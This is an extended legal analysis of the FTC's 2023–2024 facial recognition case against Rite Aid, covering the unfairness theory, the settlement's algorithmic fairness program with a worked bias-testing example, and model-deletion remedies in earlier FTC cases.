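# FTC v. Rite Aid as a template for algorithmic fairness enforcement

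## The case and the law behind it

*FTC v. Rite Aid* is an American consumer-protection case about facial recognition in drugstores. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in federal court in Pennsylvania on December 19, 2023, and filed a proposed settlement the same day. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and sets conditions on any other biometric surveillance it adopts. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners then in office, called it a baseline for an "algorithmic fairness program", his name for the testing, training, notice and other duties that those conditions impose. How far the settlement can serve as a template for other cases depends a good deal on what the FTC charged and under which law.

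### What the FTC alleged

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Most of these stores were in or near big cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. The details that follow are allegations from the FTC's complaint (2023). Rite Aid bought the technology from two vendors and built a watchlist of "persons of interest". It trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were of poor quality, including stills from security cameras, snapshots from employees' phones and photographs of driver's licenses. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely. It did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to tell them.

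Cameras captured the faces of people entering or moving through the store. Software compared each face with the watchlist and computed a confidence score, which rated how likely the two pictures were to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a near-certain match from a marginal one. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

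Thousands of these alerts were false positives that matched a shopper to someone else's picture. Some of the errors are obvious from the number and location of the alerts. In one five-day stretch, one picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020. By July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 percent of the system's total in that period, and over 99 percent of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles. The FTC gave no overall error rate. Employees had recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, so Rite Aid itself could not know how often the system was wrong.

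Employees responded to false matches by following shoppers around the store, searching them, ordering them to leave, accusing them of theft in front of family or coworkers, and in some cases calling the police. After one false match, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset.

The FTC blamed five failures:

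- **Risk assessment.** An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program named a single risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance."
- **Accuracy testing before launch.** Rite Aid asked for no test results, though one vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification.
- **Image quality.** The company wrote rules about lighting, angle and expression, and then regularly enrolled pictures that broke them.
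- **Training and oversight.** Company policy called for one or two hours of training, but in nearly all cases Rite Aid never checked that employees had received it. When an alert told employees only to observe a shopper or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing.
- **Monitoring after launch.** Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false positives, and it left entries active after they had produced hundreds of likely false alerts.

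The complaint raises race and sex as part of risk assessment. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The FTC stated in its press release that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The complaint's evidence for this is weaker because it is indirect. Alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The same pattern held for watchlist entries with typically feminine names. It is reasonable to infer higher false positive rates from this, and one incident fits that inference. Employees called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of, in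 their words, "a white lady with blonde hair". But the FTC reported no error rates by the race of the people stopped, and Rite Aid had never tried to measure them.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the facial recognition claims. It described the technology as a pilot program in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation of it began. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid moved from a pilot to full deployment, continued the practices for at least seven years, and stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, Judge Kelley B. Hodge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, as a stipulated order, meaning that the agency and the company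 agreed on its terms without a trial or a ruling on the legal theory. The order also resolved a separate charge that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data security order by failing to vet and oversee vendors who received customers' personal information.

### Unfairness, not deception

The facial recognition charge rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception concerns what a company tells people, whether a falsehood or a half-truth that omits something material. The FTC's earlier facial recognition cases, against Facebook in 2019 and the photo app maker Everalbum in 2021, were deception cases. Its 2010 case against Rite Aid was also a deception case, over the company's claims about protecting personal data. Rite Aid had said nothing about its use of facial recognition, so the FTC had little to call false and relied on unfairness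 instead.

Congress wrote a three-part test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Injury is the easiest element to meet on the alleged facts. People lost access to a pharmacy, sometimes without getting the medicine they had come for, and some faced a search or the police. The law also covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC does not have to count every victim, which Rite Aid itself did not do. Shoppers could not reasonably avoid the injury because the system was secret. Those who did not know about the cameras could not choose another store, and innocent shoppers had no way to get a stranger's bad photograph off a watchlist.

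The complaint says much less about benefits, asserting in one sentence that countervailing benefits did not outweigh the harms. Rite Aid was trying to prevent theft, and less theft could plausibly be good for customers too. Such brevity is ordinary in a complaint, but because the case settled, nobody had to weigh theft figures against wrongful stops. The way the FTC framed the charge does make its case easier to argue. If the unfair practice is running the system *without safeguards*, the benefit to weigh is arguably only what Rite Aid saved by skipping them, which looks small next to the harm of a child being searched.

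The complaint's wording supports that framing. In Count I, the FTC charged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition "without taking reasonable steps to address the risks" of harm from false-positive alerts. The count does not mention race, sex or discrimination. It refers back to the factual paragraphs, which describe unequal error rates as one of the risks Rite Aid ignored and as the reason some shoppers were especially likely to be harmed. Without the paragraphs on unequal error rates, the untested software, the blurry pictures and the 900 alerts would still support the count.

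Some descriptions of the case overstate the role of bias in the charge. The FTC's business blog summarized Count I as covering harm to "especially women consumers and consumers of color", words that the count does not contain. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* called the case the first Section 5 enforcement action based on alleged algorithmic bias, which fairly describes part of the evidence but overstates the charge. The FTC had a more direct theory available, "unfair discrimination", under which discrimination can itself be an unfair practice. It renounced that theory in August 2026, in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, and listed the complaints that had used it. The list omits Rite Aid, though it includes complaints from October 2023 and January 2024, just before and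 after the Rite Aid filing and under the same three commissioners.

### The biometric policy statement

On May 18, 2023, seven months before the lawsuit, the FTC published the *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information*, which explains how it applies Section 5 to this kind of technology. The FTC announced that day that the commissioners had adopted it 3-0 at an open meeting. The statement defines biometric information as data that depict or describe the body of an identified or identifiable person, including the face, iris, fingerprints, voice, genetics, gait and typing pattern. The definition covers both an ordinary photograph of a face and the numerical template that software derives from it, so Rite Aid's watchlist photographs would clearly have qualified.

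The statement is not a rule. In its first footnote, the FTC wrote that the document binds neither the agency nor the public, and that the agency must still prove a violation of existing law in any enforcement action. *FTC Policy Statement on Use of Biometric Information Technology Lays the Groundwork*, by lawyers at Steptoe, makes the same point but adds that such statements set out how the agency interprets the law. This one relies largely on the FTC's own past complaints. To support its list of possibly unfair practices, it cites only one case in which a court ruled, *FTC v. Wyndham*. In 2015, a federal appeals court allowed that suit over a hotel group's data security to go forward. The precedent carries some weight because the same court hears appeals from the Pennsylvania court where the FTC sued Rite Aid. But *Wyndham* concerned the hacking of servers, and the appeals court was deciding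 only whether the case could proceed.

The list has six items, and the FTC said that it was not exhaustive. Each has a counterpart in the Rite Aid complaint.

| Practice the FTC listed in May 2023 | What it alleged against Rite Aid |
|---|---|
| Failing to assess foreseeable harms before collecting biometric information | Rite Aid considered no risk to shoppers from false matches, and never checked whether accuracy varied by race or sex |
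| Failing to address known or foreseeable risks promptly | It broke its own image-quality rules and kept entries that had set off hundreds of likely false alerts |
| Collecting or using biometric information surreptitiously | It hid the system from customers and told employees to keep quiet about it |
| Failing to evaluate vendors and other third parties | It sought no evidence of accuracy from either vendor |
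| Failing to train staff properly | Its training materials barely mentioned false positives, if at all |
| Failing to monitor the technology in use | It had no procedure for tracking the rate of false positives |

The complaint and the policy statement do not match perfectly. Secrecy is not among the five failures in the complaint, though it affects whether shoppers could avoid the harm. On that point the policy statement closely fits Rite Aid's situation, since its example of unavoidable harm is a business that secretly collects biometric information as people enter or move through a store. Image quality takes up much of the complaint but has no separate item in the statement, so it has to be treated as a known risk.

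The statement goes further than Count I on unequal error rates. The FTC wrote that a practice can be unfair even if it is not equally likely to harm everyone, and that it would judge safeguards from the standpoint of whichever group is most at risk. WilmerHale's *FTC Signals Increased Scrutiny of Biometric Technologies* (2023) noted that this language seems to reach beyond legally protected classes, and described the statement as another sign that the FTC takes an expansive view of unfairness. On this reading, a higher error rate for one group is a reason to demand better safeguards, whether or not anyone has discriminated.

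The lawsuit could not have been an application of the policy statement, because Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, almost three years before the statement existed. The only conduct that the FTC described as ongoing concerned the 2010 data security order. The agency therefore had to argue that Section 5 already required these precautions, and the statement can serve at most as a later explanation of why. The statement's list of precautions closely matches the case, but the FTC quite possibly wrote it with Rite Aid in mind. The agency was demanding vendor records from Rite Aid by December 2022, and one of its attorneys, Robin Wetherill, worked on both the statement and the case.

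Business lawyers did not much like the statement. Faegre Drinker's *FTC's New Policy on Biometric Information* (2023) called its guidance obvious in some places and "unrealistic and vague" in others. Wiley's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information, Signaling a New Enforcement Priority* took almost the opposite view, calling the expected steps "relatively prescriptive". Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told TechTarget that the statement "lays out clearly" how traditional consumer-protection authority applies to biometric technology, and the ACLU also welcomed it as a clarification. The lawsuit itself was a better answer to the charge of vagueness. The law firm Perkins Coie described it as the most concrete guidance the FTC had yet given on keeping AI systems accurate and free of bias.

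Both criticisms of the statement have some merit. It is fairly prescriptive about testing, training and monitoring, but neither it nor the Rite Aid complaint sets a maximum error rate or a tolerable gap between groups. That hardly matters for a company that tested nothing, but a retailer that tests its cameras carefully and finds a modest gap between Black and White shoppers cannot tell from either document whether it may keep using them.

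## What the order requires and why Bedoya called it a baseline

The settlement order is more specific than either the complaint or the policy statement. It temporarily bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition and sets a long list of conditions on any other biometric surveillance, as well as any the company uses after the ban ends. Only the conditions could serve as a model for other companies.

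### The ban and the program

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in any store, pharmacy or online shop for five years. The FTC issued the order on March 5, 2024, so the ban lasts until about March 2029. It probably had little effect on the company, since Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in 2020.

The conditions last at least twenty years. Rite Aid must set up a monitoring program before it uses any automated system that analyzes customers' biometric information for security or surveillance. This requirement applies immediately to systems that recognize people by voice or gait, and to facial recognition once the ban ends. It does not cover ordinary security cameras that feed no such software. Most of the program's duties correspond to something the FTC alleged Rite Aid had failed to do.

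Rite Aid must begin with a written risk assessment before launching a system and repeat it every twelve months. The assessment must cover how the system's errors could affect customers, including what employees may foreseeably do to them. It must also examine the vendor's training data, the neighborhoods around the stores, and whether shoppers can avoid the system and still use the store. Rite Aid's own planning had listed bad publicity as the only risk. The neighborhood requirement addresses the FTC's allegation that the company prioritized "urban" areas and stores along public transportation routes without considering whether racial minorities would bear more of the consequences.

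The order also requires accuracy testing before launch and at least once a year afterward, under conditions that "materially replicate" actual use. A vendor's results on well-lit portraits would not meet this requirement for a store with dim cameras and blurry watchlist pictures. The tests must account for employees' role in the process and check matches against outside evidence such as government identification. Rite Aid had not measured false positives even during its pilot. Later checks in the stores were often impossible because, by July 2020, most watchlist entries had no name. Employees still recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry.

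The same tests must measure any statistically significant variation in error rates by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination. Combinations matter because a system may work fairly well for women and for Black shoppers overall but badly for Black women. Rite Aid had never looked for such differences.

Rite Aid must have a reasonable basis for putting each picture on a watchlist, and each picture must meet written quality standards. At least once a month, Rite Aid must review the list and remove pictures that break the standards or have produced two or more wrong matches. The Bronx picture with more than 1,000 alerts would have failed its first review if employees had recorded the errors. They recorded outcomes for fewer than 3 percent of its alerts, and all of those were bad matches. The order therefore also requires Rite Aid to record, for each alert, any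 finding that it was wrong and what employees did in response.

The order requires Rite Aid to train employees who operate the system every year in how to judge a match and how automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, can mislead them. Rite Aid's training had often covered little beyond using the software and adding people to the watchlist, and some employees used the system without any authorization or training. Rite Aid must also bar operators who break its rules from using the system.

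The order replaces Rite Aid's earlier secrecy with three kinds of notice. Rite Aid must post signs in stores and online that describe what the system collects and what the company does with it. It must write to people it adds to the watchlist, with the reason and instructions for getting a copy of the picture. It must also give people written notice before or when it takes a potentially harmful action against them because of an alert. An innocent shopper needs this last notice most, because she is not on the watchlist and would never receive an enrollment notice. Enrollment notices may also be hard to deliver to people whose names the store does not know, and the order does not require them where safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevent notice.

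Rite Aid must acknowledge a complaint within seven days, investigate it, and say in writing within another thirty days whether the match was wrong and why it thinks so. Shoppers had complained to the company about humiliation and racial profiling, and some complaints had revealed the unauthorized use of the system. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did nothing to improve training or oversight.

The order bars Rite Aid from keeping biometric information for more than five years, with exceptions for legal duties and express consent. The limit is shorter if the company does not need the information that long. Rite Aid had generally kept watchlist pictures indefinitely.

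The program's final provisions bar Rite Aid from launching or continuing to run a system without reliable scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate. Rite Aid must also shut down a system if errors create a risk of serious harm that changes to the program do not "substantially and timely" eliminate. These requirements address perhaps the worst alleged failure, that the company kept telling employees to act on alerts it had no good reason to trust.

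Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) noted that no independent assessor reviews Rite Aid's biometric program, though FTC orders of this type usually provide for one. The order requires outside reviews of the company's data security every two years, but the biometric assessments go to its own board, and the FTC sees them only if it asks. Bedoya apparently thought this too lenient for future cases. In his statement issued with the settlement, quoted by Morrison Foerster, he warned that later violators "should be ready to accept the appointment of an independent assessor".

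### A worked bias test

Suppose a retailer runs the bias test and gets 100 false alerts in 50,000 scans of one group and 40 in 50,000 scans of another. The false alert rates are 0.20 percent and 0.08 percent, so the first group's rate is 2.5 times the second's.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would first assume that the groups share a single rate. Pooling them gives 140 false alerts in 100,000 scans, or 0.14 percent. The next step is to divide the observed gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce in samples this large:

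z = (0.0020 − 0.0008) / √[0.0014 × 0.9986 × (1/50,000 + 1/50,000)] ≈ 5.1

The gap is about five times what chance would typically produce. If the groups had the same rate, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a million tests, so it is statistically significant by any usual standard.

That result depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the gap. With 5,000 scans per group and 10 false alerts against 4, the rates would not change, but z would fall to about 1.6, below the usual cutoff of 1.96. Because the order sets no minimum sample, a company could find no significant bias by testing too little. A huge test can make even a tiny gap significant. With 5 million scans per group, rates of 0.105 and 0.100 percent would differ significantly, though the gap is one extra false alert in 20,000 scans.

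The formula also treats every scan as independent. The order requires the express consent of everyone whose biometric information the company uses for testing, so a retailer may well recruit 500 volunteers per group and have each walk past the camera 100 times. A few volunteers who resemble someone on the watchlist could then cause most of the false alerts, and the real uncertainty would be much larger than the formula gives.

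Even a well-run test does not identify the cause of the gap. The software may be worse at telling members of one group apart, or the stores where they shop may have worse lighting. The order requires Rite Aid to look for such causes.

Like the complaint and the policy statement, the order does not specify how large a gap is tolerable. Rite Aid must measure significant differences in error rates, but the order does not require it to make the rates equal. The duty to shut down depends on the risk of harm, with unequal harm as one consideration. A 2.5-fold gap would matter a great deal if employees called the police after every alert, but much less if they checked an ID before acting.

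### Bedoya's argument

Bedoya wanted companies far from the drugstore business to study the order. His statement, in Morrison Foerster's quotation, called it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". At a Washington technology policy conference, in State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), he complained that the case had received too little attention and said he wanted to "underline the settlement, like 16 times". He returned to it in July in written testimony to a House subcommittee. Put together, his argument runs as follows:

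1. Automated decisions can cause people substantial injury.
2. People cannot avoid an injury from a system they cannot see.
3. Section 5 therefore requires companies that automate important decisions to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm.
4. The Rite Aid order shows what those measures are.

The facts of this case make the first premise hard to dispute. The second fits Rite Aid's secret cameras well but is weaker once a company discloses what it is doing. A shopper who reads a sign at the door can go to another pharmacy, if there is one nearby. Disclosure helps less when someone needs a job or a loan and every employer or lender uses similar software.

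The third step, as Bedoya put it in July, omits part of the unfairness test, namely whether benefits outweigh the injury. He had included that condition in February, when he said companies should get to know the settlement if their systems may do serious and unavoidable injury and "the benefits aren't outweighed by those harms". He evidently meant that the benefits do not outweigh the harms. With that condition restored, his claim covers fewer systems and is easier to defend.

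The fourth step is the weakest. Rite Aid accepted these terms after allegedly neglecting almost every precaution, and it does not follow that Section 5 requires as much of every other company. A monthly watchlist review may be good practice without being the legal minimum that "baseline" implies, and neither the order nor Bedoya's later remarks establish that it is one.

### Applying the order to a résumé screener

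*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) extended the argument to hiring, housing and credit. Bedoya described résumé screeners that learn from a mostly male workforce and reject women, and advertising platforms that steer housing ads away from people by sex and estimated race. For credit, he cited a lender whose pricing models made refinancing student loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges. None of these systems needs biometric information, so the order would not cover them even at Rite Aid.

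Much of the program would still suit résumé-screening software. An employer can assess the risks before launch, ask what data the vendor used to train the software, and test it on applications like those it actually receives. It can train recruiters not to defer to the score, tell applicants that software is ranking them, answer complaints, delete old résumés, and switch the system off. Bedoya's premise about invisibility also holds, since an applicant who hears nothing back cannot tell whether a person or a program rejected her. The watchlist duties have no real equivalent, because an employer normally keeps no list of suspects to purge each month. The image rules would amount only to general advice about using good data.

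The bias test is much harder to apply to hiring. An ID card will usually show whether a face match is correct, but it is difficult to know whether a screener wrongly rejected someone, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. Without reliable error rates, the employer cannot compare the errors for men and women. It can compare how often each group passes the screen, but that measures unequal outcomes rather than unequal error rates. A case built on those figures would look like a disparate-impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The FTC disavowed such claims in August 2026.

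The unfairness test also covers only injury to consumers. Borrowers and renters are plainly consumers, but it is less clear that job applicants are, since they buy nothing from the employer.

### How far a settlement reaches

The order binds only Rite Aid and its affiliates, and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Biased AI systems face the music*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, acknowledged this limit on FTC orders but argued that they still guide other companies that want to avoid scrutiny. That is sensible advice, but the order gives the FTC little extra power over those companies. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already condemned in a written decision, but consent orders do not count for this purpose. If another retailer copied Rite Aid's conduct, the FTC would still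 have to prove that the conduct was unfair.

No court has ruled on the theory either. The closest guidance is the Third Circuit's *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), in which the hotel company argued that it had no fair notice of what data security the law required. The court agreed that the FTC's earlier consent orders "were of little use" for understanding the specific requirements of Section 5, because they contain no admission of liability and focus on future conduct. But it rejected the fair notice defense, partly because the FTC had published complaints about similar failures. The court compared one of them, against CardSystems Solutions, with the Wyndham complaint and found that the allegations matched closely.

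This reasoning is awkward for Bedoya, because it makes the Rite Aid complaint a better guide to the law than the order he recommended as a baseline. It also helps him somewhat, because after December 2023 a retailer that ran untested facial recognition on blurry pictures could hardly claim it had no warning. But one that tested carefully every two years instead of every year would have a much better defense.

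The order's precision can be explained by an earlier court ruling and need not reflect a considered view of what the law demands. In 2018 a federal appeals court held an FTC data security order against LabMD unenforceable because its reasonableness standard was too vague. *New and improved*, from a University of North Carolina law journal, recounts that the agency responded with more specific orders. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) objected that these longer lists of requirements still came without legal analysis. The objection also applies to the Rite Aid order, which sets limits of two wrong matches and five years of retention without explaining why Section 5 would require those numbers.

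Bedoya's statement gave only his own views, as he told the subcommittee. All three commissioners voted for the complaint and the settlement, but he alone issued a statement. His opinion still mattered in practice because commissioners decide which cases the agency brings, and in February he said "we will be very interested in applying it". The FTC's own advice, on its business blog, was narrower. It was for companies that use "AI or other automated biometric surveillance technologies" and didn't mention hiring, housing or credit.

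### The order as a compliance guide

Many business lawyers took Bedoya's broader view. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) reported his baseline remark two days after the filing. Morrison Foerster read the order as guidance on hiring, advertising and pricing systems. Cooley called the settlement a roadmap and advised companies to start with an inventory of every algorithm they use. Cooley also pointed to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools. That law gives employers in the city a firmer reason to test their tools than the Rite Aid settlement does.

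Zweifel-Keegan was more specific about who should pay attention. He considered the case most relevant to retailers with facial recognition, then to other users of biometrics, then to companies whose AI systems carry foreseeable risks to consumers. He expected people to look back on it as the first step toward "a common law of AI governance". Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, mostly discussed the order's terms.

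Perkins Coie observed that the FTC had broadly modeled the program on the information security programs in its earlier orders. Those programs specify a process of assessment, safeguards and review more than a result. The resemblance probably made the order easier to adopt, since a company with a security program already has someone in charge and a yearly review. It also helps explain why the order sets no maximum error rate.

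Some of the advice differed from the order in important ways. Cooley reported that Rite Aid must periodically assess its vendors for algorithmic bias, but the recurring vendor reviews in the order concern data security. DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) described the testing as a way to "identify and rectify" significant bias, which goes beyond the order's duty to measure it. The firm also suggested that deployment "may be reconsidered" if a company cannot remedy the risks it finds, which is weaker than the order's requirement that Rite Aid turn the system off.

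## Deleting models: from Everalbum and Kurbo to Rite Aid

Besides the ban and the monitoring program, the order required Rite Aid to delete the pictures it had used for facial recognition, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion. Disgorgement ordinarily means giving up the profits of wrongdoing, and the algorithmic version extends that principle to what a company built from data it obtained unlawfully.

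Deleting the data alone would not achieve that. A company trains a face recognition model by running many photographs through it and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it matches faces well. The model will still work if the company then deletes the photographs. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner throughout this period, argued that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from "any algorithm developed using it". The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes her as saying that the FTC's authority comes from its general power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

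### Everalbum

The FTC first ordered this kind of deletion in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* gave the firm ten days to delete the data and any work product that came from it even in part, "including any algorithms or equations". The firm also had to give the FTC the name and address of everyone it had shared the data with. The firm did not oppose the FTC's motion for judgment.

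Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that sorted users' pictures by the faces in them. According to the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), the FTC charged the company with deceiving users in two ways. A help article told users that face recognition stayed off unless they turned it on, when for most of them it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The FTC noted that the default did not apply in the European Union or in Illinois, Texas and Washington, three states that had their own laws on biometric data.

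Everalbum had meanwhile used images taken from users' photos in four efforts to develop face recognition technology. The technology from one of these efforts went into both the app and the services the company sold to other businesses under the name Paravision.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* introduced the term "Affected Work Product" for "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. Everalbum had 90 days to delete these models and algorithms and confirm the deletion under oath. It had 30 days to delete the photos of users who had asked to close their accounts, and 90 days to delete face embeddings (numerical descriptions that software computes from a face) unless the user had consented to them.

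The clause on models was broader than the deception. The company could keep a user's embedding if she consented, but it had to delete any model built from users' photos, even if they had consented. Neither count alleged that the training itself was deceptive.

Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and called this "an important course correction". In 2019 the FTC had settled with Google and Facebook without making them give up technology that he considered tainted. He regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty, but the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company has also broken a specific rule.

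Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC in the one-year compliance report the order required that it had deleted everything on time. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, months before the FTC announced the case. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* adds that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms by the time the settlement became final.

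Paravision also reported that it had not used Ever's data to train the technology it was now selling, which it described as among the highest ranked in the world. These claims all come from the company. If they are true, Paravision had to retrain its models after the deletion but kept its customers and whatever its engineers had learned from the first models.

### Weight Watchers and Kurbo

The next case involved a weight-loss app that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered to children as young as eight, who recorded their food, activity and weight. A federal rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's signup process encouraged younger children to claim to be over 13. Hundreds of users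 did so and later changed their birthdates to show that they were younger, but kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. The FTC also objected that the companies had kept children's data indefinitely.

A federal court approved the settlement on March 3, 2022. The companies paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, which the FTC could seek because they had allegedly broken the COPPA rule and not only Section 5. The settlement reused Everalbum's term "Affected Work Product", which here meant any model or algorithm that the companies had built even partly with "Personal Information Collected from Children", as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley. The companies had 90 days to delete these models. They had 30 days to destroy the data itself, unless a parent had by then received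 notice and consented.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* treated the deletion clause as the significant part of the settlement. The clause may have had little practical effect, though, since a diet app can run without a trained model. A commentary on the legal news site JD Supra noted that nothing indicated which algorithms, if any, the clause covered.

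The FTC used the remedy more often after that. A 2023 news story excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a proposed settlement that would require Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed. Another proposed settlement would require an education technology company to delete models built from students' data.

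### What Rite Aid had to delete

Everalbum and Kurbo allegedly obtained or kept data improperly, whereas Rite Aid's alleged wrongdoing was mainly in how it used a facial recognition system it had bought. The deletion clause in Rite Aid's order nevertheless has much the same wording as the clauses in the earlier orders. The FTC gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete all photos and videos of consumers used or collected in operating the system, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion under oath.

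Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify every third party that had received this material, instruct each one in writing to delete it, and demand written confirmation. It had to forward any replies to the FTC within ten days. Government agencies were exempt, so police departments could keep any pictures that Rite Aid had given them.

| | Everalbum (2021) | Weight Watchers/Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2024) |
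|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrong | Misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Collecting children's data without parental consent and keeping it too long | Using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards |
| Who built the model | Everalbum | Unclear whether there was one | Two outside vendors supplied the system |
| What had to go | Photos of users who had left, face embeddings made without consent, and models built from any user's images | Children's data without parental consent, and models built from children's data | All photos and videos used in the system, and any data or models derived from them |
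| Deadline | 30 days for photos, 90 for embeddings and models | 30 days for data, 90 for models | 45 days |
| Third parties | No duty to contact them | Apparently no duty to contact them | Rite Aid had to find them and tell them to delete within 60 days |

According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid's two vendors operated the technology on its behalf. They may well have held copies of the watchlist too, so the third-party duty matters. It is less clear whether the clause covers the vendors' own models. Facial recognition software normally turns each picture into an embedding to compare a shopper with the watchlist. Those embeddings are data derived from Rite Aid's pictures, so they had to be deleted. If a vendor had also used the pictures to train or improve its model, the model would be derived from them "in part", and Rite Aid would have had to tell the vendor to delete it.

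But if a vendor trained its model entirely on other people's faces and only ran it on Rite Aid's pictures, the clause would not cover the model on the natural reading of "derived", because the pictures contributed nothing to it. The vendor could keep selling the same software to other stores. It is not publicly clear whether either vendor trained on Rite Aid's pictures.

Even where the clause applies and Rite Aid must send an instruction, the order does not generally require an independent vendor to obey it. But Rite Aid would have to pass a vendor's written refusal on to the FTC, which could then investigate the vendor.

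### Disgorgement or recall

Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (UC Irvine Law Review) that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. Margot Kaminski called the distinction convincing in a 2025 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

Data-based deletion makes a company give up a model it trained on data it had no right to use, even if the model works well and harms nobody. Use-based deletion depends instead on what the model does once people use it. Lee compares it to a product recall, where a regulator must show a pattern of dangerous defects but not that anybody broke the law in making the product. The two remedies "happen to share the same mechanics", since both end with a company deleting a model.

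Lee treats Rite Aid as a shift away from data-based cases such as Everalbum and Kurbo, and the order's wording supports her. Rite Aid had to tell third parties that, according to the FTC, it had "used that information in a manner that was unfair". The clause also requires deleting pictures of people whom employees had correctly identified as shoplifters. Unlawful collection would not easily explain that requirement, but it makes sense if the whole watchlist was unsafe to use.

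The Rite Aid clause is an incomplete recall, though. If the software was defective, the clause leaves it on the market unless a vendor had trained it on Rite Aid's pictures. If the software was adequate and the trouble came from blurry pictures and untrained employees, deleting a model would not fix that either. The five-year ban and the testing duties deal with those problems more directly. The deletion clause is most useful against the watchlist, because another store or vendor could have used surviving copies of its many poor pictures to accuse the wrong person again.

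This fits Lee's broader criticism that deletion often misses the party responsible. One company may train a general model, another may adapt it, and a third may use it. An order against the third may not correct the source of the problem, while an order that reaches the general model may hurt businesses that had been using it harmlessly for something else. If a vendor had mixed Rite Aid's pictures into software it sold to fifty other customers, full compliance with Rite Aid's deletion instruction could have disrupted all fifty.

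Lee would allow deletion where the offense is egregious or the potential harm great, but she thinks many cases will meet neither condition. She points out that regulators of ordinary products have milder options, such as warning labels and repairs, before they stop sales. The Rite Aid order already takes a similar approach to future systems, requiring the company to fix the problems it finds and to shut a system down only if the fixes fail.

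### Proportion and deterrence

In *The Deletion Remedy*, Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) objects to the words "in whole or in part". He calls the resulting policy a "no bad bytes" rule because a small amount of unlawful data can force the deletion of an entire model.

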